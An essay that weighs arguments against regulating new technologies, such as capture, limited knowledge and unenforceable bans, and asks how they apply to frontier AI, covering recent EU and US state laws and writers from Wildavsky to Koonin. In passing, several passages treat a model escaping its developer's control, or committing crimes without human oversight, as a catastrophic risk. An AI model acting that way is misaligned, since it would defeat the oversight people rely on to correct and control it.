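# Arguments Against Regulating Emerging Technologies, and Whether They Hold for Advanced AI

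## What regulating a new technology can mean, and where AI law stands

Regulating an emerging technology means using public authority to shape how people develop, sell or use it before its effects are well understood. Governments have done this with drugs, aircraft, nuclear power and genetic engineering, and they have now begun to do it with artificial intelligence. For decades, some economists, lawyers and technologists have argued that governments should hold back because regulators gradually come to serve the industries they oversee, know too little to write good rules for something new, and cannot enforce the rules they write.

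The debate over regulating AI is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People can easily argue past one another because "regulation" can mean anything from a worldwide ban to a voluntary code of conduct for companies. An objection to one kind of regulation may not apply to another.

### Forms of control, from strongest to weakest

The strongest measure is relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up the development of a technology, or research leading to it, because of its dangers. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed it in 2000 for some work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A state that wants relinquishment needs fairly little technical knowledge, because it has to define what it forbids but doesn't have to tell good products from bad ones. However, it must be able to detect the forbidden work in any laboratory or data centre,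 including those abroad, indefinitely. A moratorium is the same prohibition with an end date or an end condition. It requires the same ability to detect forbidden work for a shorter time, but the state must also decide what would have to be true before work could resume.

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority, or a body it authorises, has approved it, as with new drugs. This form of regulation requires the most knowledge, because officials must decide in advance, case by case, whether a product is safe enough, and they need a standard that lets them refuse approval. They also need the power to stop anyone who proceeds without it.

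Some rules that look like licensing are registration requirements. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers details such as names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the text gives officials no power to reject a filing because the model looks dangerous.

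Mandatory testing or auditing allows development to continue but requires someone to check it. A tester checks the product against a standard, while an auditor checks the company's conduct against a set of rules, often the company's own. In both cases, the state needs examiners and the legal power to give them access. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the EU's AI Office to enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff, seal rooms, order access to the system itself and appoint outside experts when examining AI systems under its direct supervision. Companies that resist face penalty payments that accrue daily.

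Examiners are harder to create by law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, delayed its audit requirement until 2030 so that a "nascent industry" of AI auditors could grow. The enacted law has no audit requirement. Governments also have too few in-house testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models, had an operating budget of $15 million in mid-2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the center needed $84 million a year, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

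Disclosure duties ask much less of the state. Under SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a large developer must do four main things:

- publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk
- publish a report with each new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger

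The developer writes its own standard, so officials do not have to know what a safe model looks like. New York's act works the same way, with penalties of up to $1 million the first time a developer breaks its own framework and up to $3 million after that. The state does need to be able to catch false statements, which may be difficult because both laws let companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

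The measures so far are mainly ex ante rules, which apply before a company builds or releases a product. Liability is an ex post rule, under which a court makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. The state doesn't have to form a view of the technology in advance, but courts must be able to trace a harm to its cause, and the defendant must have enough money to pay. If the harm exceeded any company's assets, no company could pay for it in full.

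Legislatures can expand or limit developers' liability. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let the attorney general sue for damages if they did not. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, would instead free developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

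Voluntary standards are the weakest form of regulation. They require almost nothing of the state, which gets only what companies are willing to give. But if developers cannot in practice refuse a formally voluntary process, it is de facto licensing. It then raises the same objections as a licence, with fewer procedural protections for the applicant.

### How a frontier model is made and released

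A training run for a frontier model uses thousands of specialised processors, or chips, in data centres. In the first and largest phase, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across data that represents nearly the entire internet, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce its errors. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The finished weights are stored in files that anyone with access can copy quickly. To deploy the model, or make it available to others, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

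A law can regulate the sale of chips, the start of a large training run, the security of a model's weights, the model's release, and what users do with it afterwards. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them, and little remains to regulate except use. Many companies also use a model internally before they release it, so the California and New York laws cover internal use as well as deployment.

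Few companies operate at the early points. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of American firms that could make one at five to ten. Legislators have mostly singled out these firms with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. California and New York both set it at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and count later fine-tuning along with the original training run.

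Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this proxy will last. Developers can now get better answers from a finished model by giving it more computing power while it works on a question, and the threshold does not count that computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

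### Rules on use and rules on development

A rule can govern how people use AI or how companies develop it. Koonin (2026) rests his argument on this distinction in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper. He accepts rules on use, such as those for hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or policing, because a government can regulate what happens inside its own borders. He objects to rules on development because that work goes on in dozens of countries, with published methods and commercially available chips, so no single government can decide what capabilities exist. He argues that talking about "regulating AI" as one project makes development rules look more feasible than they are.

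The two can be hard to distinguish. In July 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not put a system on the market if it is intended to produce such material, or if it foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. Nobody may use a system for this purpose. But the preamble states that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, so the ban covers sale and use but not development.

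American states differ in the same way. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts Colorado's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems and their deployment, with California's SB 53, which focuses on the development of frontier models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on the use of AI are often more onerous than rules on models, because every business that adopts AI has to comply, and the cost of complying deters customers. Use rules are also not obviously easier to put into effect. In the EU's AI Act, the high-risk rules mostly depend on how AI is used (in employment, education, law enforcement, migration and so on), while the duties on providers of general-purpose models apply to development. When the EU amended the act in July 2026, it postponed the high-risk rules but left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. It explained that technical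 standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment procedures.

Koonin's point about global reach still holds. But he is somewhat too confident that use rules are feasible, since a law that covers thousands of products in many industries needs a large administrative system, and Europe did not have one ready.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model. A firm that spent more than a set amount on AI research or computing would be covered, whichever model it was building, and its duties could include things that are not properties of a model, such as guarding against sabotage by insiders. California and New York partly take this approach. Their laws use a compute threshold to decide which models are covered, but place the heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

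### AI law in December 2026

Official texts set the dates for the EU's prohibitions and high-risk rules and for New York's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* covers the other stages of the AI Act, and DLA Piper (2026) compares the starting dates of the three American state laws.

| Law | Main content | Applies from | Date given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | Bans on particular systems and uses | 2 February 2025; ban on AI-generated abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from 2 December 2026 | European Union |
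| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Transparency duties; further duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Requirements for systems and their providers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses (originally 2 August 2026); 2 August 2028 for regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) | European Union; original dates, Future of Privacy Forum |
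| California SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports | 1 January 2026 | DLA Piper |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure, incident reports, registration | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Disclosure, incident reports, annual independent audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | DLA Piper |
| US federal government | Voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators | Executive order of June 2026 | Koonin |

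New York's act, as first signed, was to take effect ninety days after becoming law, but the amendment moved this to 1 January 2027. Koonin's paper wrongly lists it among the laws already in effect in 2026. To prepare, the state has opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

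The California and New York laws share most of their wording, including the definition of catastrophic risk. Both define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

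Illinois goes further than either and is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. They see a growing patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. The second description seems closer for the basic disclosure duties, since a developer can largely write one framework and publish it everywhere.

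The federal government has no comparable statute, and the Trump administration has opposed the states' laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that such an order lacks the preemptive force of an act of Congress. In March 2026 the administration urged Congress to adopt a uniform national standard. The June order followed. Its text rules out reading it as authorising mandatory licensing, although Axios describes companies as under heavy pressure to cooperate.

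Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI safety law. The main bills include the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is at the prohibition end of the scale, and the FRONTIER Act, which is part of the debate about oversight without a central licensing agency.

### The objections

Three objections recur whenever a government proposes to control a new technology:

- Capture: regulation bends towards the interests of the regulated industry or another special interest, so the largest AI companies would end up with rules that suit them and burden their competitors.
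- Knowledge: no central authority can gather the dispersed and changing knowledge that good rules need, so the rules will miss the real dangers or soon go out of date.
- Enforcement: a government cannot reliably detect or stop forbidden work, so its rules will bind the law-abiding while others carry on.

Three more usually accompany them:

- Foreign rivalry: a country that restrains its own developers hands the lead to countries that do not.
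- Cost: rules delay or prevent useful products, and the people who would have benefited never find out what they lost.
- Abuse of power: officials who can block a technology can use that power to reward friends, punish critics or control what the public may see.

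## The case for letting new technologies develop without prior permission

Most objections to regulating new technology concern what governments do badly, but one would apply even to a competent and honest government. According to this argument, societies become safer by trying new things and correcting what goes wrong, so requiring proof of safety in advance prevents the learning that makes people safe. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this argument most fully in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Later writers turned it into a policy for new technologies, including AI.

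### Safety through trial and error

Wildavsky contrasted two strategies for dealing with danger. Under anticipation, a central authority predicts and prevents harms. Under resilience, people build the knowledge, wealth and organisation to recover from harms after they occur, including harms that nobody foresaw. Resilience grows by trial and error, as many people experiment separately, some fail, and the rest learn from the failures.

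Wildavsky had set out the core of the reasoning nine years earlier in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He attacked the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. People can't know how a new thing will turn out until they try it, so the rule forbids everything new. He thought it would have blocked the steam engine.

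Requiring proof of safety before a technology is released also does harm over time. Early versions are unreliable, and they become safer as users run into faults and makers correct them. The rule reduces the number of trials, so more faults go uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also expensive, because people can always imagine more harms. Small organisations can't afford that proof, so large ones take over, and a society that had many independent approaches ends up with a few. An unexpected failure then happens everywhere at once, and the money that might have paid for a response has already been spent on precautions.

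Anticipation can work, but according to Wildavsky and Wildavsky in *Risk and Safety*, it requires an authority to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy will prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs less foresight and more wealth. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite the legal writer Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income lowers risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. On this view, a precaution that makes people poorer may lead to deaths elsewhere. Precautions can also be dangerous in themselves. Nichols and Wildavsky pointed out in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device in a reactor interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes creating a new hazard.

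In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short (1990) reviewed Wildavsky's 1988 book and accepted that long-term safety requires some early risk-taking. But he thought Wildavsky went too far in inferring from society's growing safety that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Much of the improvement came from scientists who discovered hazards, and from public health monitoring that governments set up in anticipation of trouble. Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across a whole society and paid little attention to who bore them. The first objection is strong because both theories would predict rising life expectancy, so the rise can't show which is right.

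### Which errors people can learn from

People can learn from an error only if they survive it, notice it and work out what caused it. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, studied how the United States had handled five hazards, including toxic chemicals, nuclear power and early genetic engineering, and explained why such hazards are poorly suited to trial and error. A single trial can affect the whole planet. Some errors are irreversible, or nearly so. A contaminated aquifer, for example, can take centuries to recover. Evidence of harm also accumulates slowly, taking about 25 years to become persuasive for the pesticide DDT and longer for lead and asbestos.

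Morone and Woodhouse's findings supported Wildavsky more than this suggests. American beekeepers noticed soon after the 1870s that the new pesticides were harming their bees. Entomologists then netted a tree with bees inside, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers not to spray until their trees had finished blossoming. Arsenic on fruit, dead wildlife and resistant insects each prompted later corrections. In 1970 residues of DDT and similar pesticides in food were uncomfortably close to the accepted limit, but by the 1980s the expected intake of malathion, a less persistent pesticide, was below 1 percent of its limit. Morone and Woodhouse admitted that trial and error had worked better than they had thought possible.

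But these errors were survivable, and a beekeeper whose bees had died could look for the cause in the next orchard. Morone and Woodhouse did not think the method would work for the more than 60,000 chemicals then in use. They wanted to combine it with other precautions: limiting the damage a failure can do, erring on the side of caution, testing in advance, and deciding which risks deserve attention first. They found the most complete example of this combination in genetic engineering, where safety rules helped calm the fears of the mid-1970s by the end of that decade.

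The possible harms from AI vary widely in severity. When a company's chatbot misstates its refund policy, the harm is minor, and the customer notices it and knows whom to blame. But if a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, the harm might be irreversible.

One of Wildavsky's assumptions also fits AI poorly. As Short reports, Wildavsky held that backups and competing suppliers protect a system so long as they fail independently. But a developer runs many copies of a frontier model with the same weights, so they all share the same flaws. And only a handful of firms can build such a model. Wildavsky's idea of decentralised experiment describes the thousands of businesses that use AI better than it describes the few that develop it.

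### From trial and error to permission by default

In 2004, the philosopher Max More turned a similar outlook into a rule for decisions, the proactionary principle. It answers the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible harm justifies restraint before the harm is proven. More puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. He argues that decision-makers should count the losses a restriction would cause, including missed benefits, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should consider restricting an activity only if its possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and they should keep any restriction as narrow as will work.

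Wildavsky and Wildavsky make a related complaint about San Francisco, which wrote the precautionary principle into law in 2003. Under the city's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. In their view, this lets officials assume that the measure itself harms nobody's health, when they ought to prove it.

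Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst inspired by Wildavsky's work, supports what he calls permissionless innovation, the view that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear. In *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, a chapter of his book *Evasive Entrepreneurs*, Thierer (2020) argues that people adapt to new technology by experimenting, and that the public can reject a product without help from the state. For example, Google launched its Glass smart glasses in 2013 and withdrew them from ordinary consumers within two years. The $1,500 price may have been one reason, but people also found the glasses creepy.

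Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan applied the idea to AI in a 2018 article for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. They recommended that governments:

- make permissionless innovation the general default and remove barriers to entry
- rely on existing law and the courts, and wait for insurers and competitors to respond
- encourage self-regulation and public education
- keep or widen the immunity of intermediaries for what third parties do with their services
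- reserve new legal measures for "truly hard problems", and check that the benefits exceed the costs

Driverless cars were their main example of the harm caution can do. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and the article cites a model in which a 5 percent regulatory delay leads to another 15,500 deaths. That estimate depends on the forecast that driverless cars will be much safer than human drivers. Still, it shows why Thierer thinks inaction needs as much justification as action, since delaying a technology can lead to deaths even if nobody can identify the people it would have saved.

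The recommendation that injured people rely on the courts is in tension with the recommendation to give intermediaries immunity, which removes some of the defendants those people could have sued.

### Dickinson's argument from history

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) offers a legal theory for this position. He begins with history, arguing that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate against it, and that the resulting laws tend to protect established firms and suppress experimentation.

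The Catholic Church at first hailed the printing press as a divine art. After Protestants used it to spread the Reformation, the Church required papal authorisation for new books and drew up an index of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers and appointed censors to read books before publication. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot contagion". In 1954 the Senate held hearings on comic books and juvenile delinquency, and publishers adopted a strict code to keep the government from regulating them.

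Dickinson also gives the example of the passenger elevator. Courts dealt with early accidents under the ordinary law of negligence, which requires reasonable care, but legislatures wrote special rules anyway. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute. Minnesota required operators to be licensed, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

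His second step is that general law, meaning rules that apply to everyone, such as those on negligence, contract and fraud, can handle new technologies case by case. Courts may have to clarify how a rule applies, but they seldom need a new one. His third step is an argument against technology-specific rules. Legislators and agencies lack the knowledge to write them well and are captured by industry, officials enforce the rules selectively, and slow procedures prevent agencies from updating them. He concludes that legal change in response to technology should be rare, modest and general.

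Dickinson's history is selective. Most of his cases are panics about media, in which people feared moral or political harm and the fear looks silly in hindsight. Asbestos, lead and DDT are counterexamples, since people used them for decades before the evidence of harm was persuasive. Elevators did kill people, and some of the statutes he cites required safety clutches and automatic doors. He concedes that he worries mainly about regulatory capture and outdated rules, and that unwise safety standards are a lesser danger.

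His account of printing also includes a point against his own argument. The Crown turned to licensing because punishment after publication came too late, when many copies of a seditious pamphlet could already be in circulation. The Crown's purpose was bad, but its reasoning about timing was sound and applies equally to open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release.

### How far existing law reaches

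Dickinson is most persuasive on harms that only seem new. In 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its Llama model had generated a false statement that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Although no person wrote the statement, Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that defamation has never required a human author. It requires publication and fault, and a company can be at fault for designing the model badly or for continuing to publish a falsehood after learning of it.

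He makes the same case for consumer protection, where he discusses dark patterns, which are website designs that pressure or mislead customers, such as a countdown timer for a sale that has no deadline. The common law of fraud covers deliberate lies told to induce someone to act, whatever form they take. The Federal Trade Commission Act and similar state laws also forbid deceptive business practices even without proof of intent.

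Suppose a criminal clones a woman's voice from an online video, phones her father, and persuades him to send bail money. By Dickinson's reasoning, this is plainly fraud, and a prosecutor doesn't need an AI statute to charge it. If the police find the caller, a court can punish him and order him to repay the money.

The father may struggle to recover his money if the caller can't be found, lives abroad or has spent it. He might then seek compensation from the company that supplied the cloning tool. The company didn't lie to him, but he could argue that it was careless to let anyone clone a voice without the owner's consent. However, the negligence rules on which Dickinson relies mainly protect people from physical harm, and his loss is purely financial. Automation also lets one criminal place thousands of calls, each costing the victim too little to justify a lawsuit. A legislature that wanted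 toolmakers to check for consent before anyone was hurt would probably have to pass a law.

A defender of existing law could answer that the problem is too few police, and that a consent check would burden the many people who clone voices honestly. That may be right for some tools. But Dickinson mostly shows that the law forbids the harm, not that it prevents the harm or compensates the victim.

He is franker about physical injuries. A driverless car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody may be able to say whether the programming, the training data or some interaction between systems was responsible. Dickinson offers courts several options:

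- They can leave the loss where it falls, and let people insure themselves.
- They can impose strict liability, which makes the company pay without proof of fault.
- They can presume carelessness from the accident itself and require the company to disprove it, an approach that helped plaintiffs who sued Toyota over cars that accelerated on their own.
- They can compare the system's record with the average harm that humans and other AI systems cause at the same task, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes.

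All of these build on established law, but they would affect developers very differently. Wildavsky would have rejected at least one. As Short recounts, he complained that strict liability had turned American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, into another kind of anticipation, because doctors ordered needless tests and companies kept products off the market for fear of lawsuits. Relying on existing law therefore leaves open how strict that law should be. Short doubted that tort law did much to deter companies from causing injuries that take years to appear.

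### What the defenders' own exceptions would allow

Dickinson tests general law on three kinds of AI harm: false statements, crashes and deceptive designs. These usually leave someone who can sue. What Wildavsky and Thierer wrote about exceptions is a better guide for harms on a much larger scale.

In a 1979 letter, Wildavsky accepted that leaving everything to resilience would overload a society's ability to respond, and he proposed guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. They were describing a society that had lost confidence in its institutions or its surroundings, so they stopped short of recommending this, but they accepted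 the reasoning for making an exception to resilience when recovery is impossible.

The 1988 book set a harder test. By Short's account, Wildavsky now favoured anticipation only where people could predict the change well and knew what to do about it. A risk from advanced AI can pass the earlier test and fail this one. A model that escaped its developer's control would surely count among the most dangerous evils, but nobody can predict such an event with confidence, and experts disagree about the remedy. A model's help with biological weapons comes closer to passing both tests, because a developer can check for it before release and block the answers.

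Wildavsky also rejected the argument that a very bad worst case justifies extra caution. He argued that a risk assessment already weighs each outcome by its probability and severity, so adding caution at the end counts the severity twice. The logic is correct, but it supports neither side without the probabilities, which are in dispute for AI catastrophe.

Thierer asks anyone who wants to slow or stop a technology to show that the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life and limb. Because he joins these with "or", a catastrophic harm would qualify even if it were neither immediate nor highly probable. In Communications of the ACM, he and O'Sullivan likewise name "killer robots" and other existential threats as candidates for control. More's principle sets a higher bar for restrictions, since it rules them out when a harm is severe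 but improbable.

Some existing AI rules are acceptable by the standards in Wildavsky's letter and Thierer's list. The California and New York laws target catastrophic risks on the scale that both men treat as exceptions. They also keep development permitted by default, because developers don't have to wait for officials to approve a model. The incident reports they require support trial and error by letting others learn from errors that a company might otherwise keep to itself. Required tests for a few catastrophic capabilities would probably be acceptable too. A licence requirement for every frontier model would not be, nor would a ban on development unless its supporters had first demonstrated the danger.

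That burden of proof is harder to meet for AI than it was for pesticides. Anyone outside the pesticide companies could count dead bees, but the company that builds a frontier model holds much of the evidence about it. If critics must demonstrate danger before the government may act, they need access to that evidence, which voluntary disclosure doesn't guarantee. So a defender of permissionless innovation who wants to keep the burden on critics has a good reason to support mandatory disclosure and outside testing.

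## The case that banning a technology cannot work

Even Wildavsky and Thierer would let governments restrict a technology whose failures could be catastrophic. But several writers have argued that bans on valuable technologies fail because somebody will carry on in secret or in another country. They were responding to Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a *Wired* essay that called for relinquishment.

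### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and no enemy of technology. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines that might match human intelligence by about 2030. The products of these fields may be able to copy themselves, so an engineered virus can spread from a single accident, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. The new technologies also require no rare materials or large facilities. Nuclear weapons required uranium or plutonium and closely guarded information, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would soon let a small group, or even one person, cause mass destruction.

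Joy considered other ways to avoid the danger. People could settle space, but most would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Engineers could build defences, such as the protective nanomachines that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed. Joy thought these might attack the living world, much as an immune system can attack its own body. He concluded that people would have to give up the most dangerous lines of development and some kinds of knowledge.

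His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. By his account, the country recognised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so it was safer never to make them.

For enforcement, Joy proposed inspections of laboratories and computer networks, under a regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale". He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it. He admitted that verification becomes harder the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work, that these technologies don't divide neatly into military and commercial uses, and that inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. He called verification difficult but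 not unsolvable, and gave few details of how to do it.

### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real. His own forecasts had alarmed Joy, and he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But in *Promise and Peril* (2000), he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology, for instance, results from a general trend towards smaller components, to which many projects with different goals contribute, so a government cannot close it down like a single project. In his *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he argued that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology, which would require "a Brave New World totalitarian scenario".

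Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would make the dangers worse. Research would continue underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation. Terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise, and the people who might have built defences would lack the knowledge to do so. He compared the problem to computer viruses, which people once feared would destroy computer networks. Protective software largely kept up with viruses because many programmers understood them. In 2000 he estimated the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks.

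Computer viruses are a weak comparison for the dangers Joy had in mind, because programmers could survive each virus and learn from it. Kurzweil answers that people would respond far more seriously to something lethal. They surely would, but their response to an engineered plague could still come too late.

His point about underground research also assumes that secrecy would not slow the work much. A ban does leave the work to people willing to break the law, but they have to recruit staff, buy equipment and raise money in secret, which would usually slow them down. How much depends on the technology. Hiding is a serious obstacle for someone who needs a large factory but may be a minor one for a lone biologist.

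*Open the Future*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, agrees that attempts at control drive development underground, but says the beneficiaries are secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations. These have far more money than most terrorists, so a ban might slow them less. Yet the essay rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed course, and urges people to choose the future they want.

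Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that researchers should not build machines able to replicate in the natural environment. He also suggested banning replicating machines that carry their own instructions for replication. Replicating machines would instead have to get the instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Beyond these rules, he wanted oversight by regulators, computer-assisted surveillance by the police and investment in defences.

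This narrower ban would sacrifice far fewer benefits than Joy's, but by Joy's own reasoning it is harder to verify. Under a ban on all nanotechnology, any nanotechnology laboratory would be evidence of a crime, whereas a ban on only self-replicating machines would require inspectors to work out what each laboratory was making. Kurzweil conceded that his safeguards would mainly prevent accidents, and that a determined attacker could get around them, as people had got around copy protection on music. Against attackers he relied on better defences and on surveillance, so he too expected the state to watch for dangerous work.

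### McGinnis's argument about AI

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, was answering Joy as well as people who wanted to prohibit battlefield robots. His argument has five main premises:

1. Computing power is central to military strength, so governments have strong reasons to keep developing AI. The American military had 10 Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007.
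2. If the United States gave up AI alone, rogue states would have even more reason to develop it. Only a worldwide agreement could work.
3. Nobody could verify such an agreement. International institutions already fail to verify bans on nuclear weapons, which involve relatively few technologies and substantial infrastructure. There are many routes to advanced AI, and people can do the research "in a garage".
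4. A government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the research is easy to do and the resulting products are lucrative.
5. Advanced AI need not be dangerous. Evolution gave humans a drive to put their own welfare first, but AI won't be a direct product of evolution. The likelier problem is indifference to people, which programmers can correct by making the system take account of human values.

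He concluded that the government should fund research into "friendly AI", meaning AI that won't decide on its own to harm people, instead of prohibiting or heavily regulating AI. He thought officials knew too little to write requirements for friendly AI, or to define it clearly enough to offer a prize for it. He proposed a programme modelled on the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in the United States. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would select projects that would advance AI and include safeguards. The programme would start small and expand if it produced results. He thought that if friendly AI kept a lead in computing power, it could help people guard against more dangerous kinds.

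McGinnis also harshly criticized the scientists' oath. He argued that many scientists would refuse to take it because they didn't share Joy's forecasts. Many governments would not let their scientists keep it, and industry would reward those who broke it. Even scientists who wanted to comply couldn't predict which discoveries would advance AI.

These are good reasons not to rely on scientists to abstain. But McGinnis describes the oath as Joy's main idea for putting relinquishment into practice, when Joy proposed it alongside inspections. McGinnis also ignores the duty to report violations. A single employee who follows that duty can expose a secret project, whereas a promise to abstain fails if even a few capable scientists break it.

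McGinnis's case against a ban is also in tension with his case for public funding. If a few people in a garage could build an AI that surpassed human intelligence, a government programme couldn't count on staying ahead of them. But if a lead in computing power offers real protection, computing power matters a great deal, and a state might be able to restrict it. McGinnis could reply that a ban has to catch every dangerous project, while a publicly funded programme only has to stay ahead of them. That is fair, but it is also a reason to combine funding with restrictions, since restrictions that slowed the dangerous projects would make the lead easier to keep.

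McGinnis's premises don't fully support his conclusion. He opposes "complex regulations" as well as prohibition, but a government that struggles to find researchers in garages might still be able to impose safety tests on large companies that operate openly. He also limited his claim about enforcement to the technology and geopolitics of the time. In 2010, he could describe AI researchers as working in institutions no richer than colleges, but few organisations can now afford to build a frontier model.

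### Koonin's three problems

Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, makes this argument about today's frontier models. He thinks three problems limit what governments can do about the development of AI, as opposed to its use.

The verification problem is that inspectors have nothing distinctive to look for. He compares AI with two kinds of weapon that governments have tried to control:

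| Technology | Signs that inspectors or intelligence agencies can look for | Koonin's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enrichment plants, reactors, uranium and plutonium supplies, seismic and atmospheric traces | Highly detectable, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded inspectors for periods |
| Biological weapons | Orders for dangerous DNA sequences, large trials on people or animals, vaccination of a country's own population before an attack | Partly detectable |
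| Advanced AI | Nothing equivalent, since chips and data centres have many ordinary uses and anyone with a model's weights can copy them in seconds | Least detectable |

He adds that AI is making biological weapons harder to detect because it can help people design new sequences that screening databases might not recognise.

To show how easily developers could hide, Koonin gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers, which he says would look like weather forecasting from outside. But frontier training runs are much larger, so the example doesn't show that anyone could hide them. It also leaves out the company that rents out the computers, which knows who its customer is and how much computing power they have used. His evidence supports the claim that governments can't prevent capable AI in general, but whether they could detect the most advanced projects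 depends on facts about chips and data centres.

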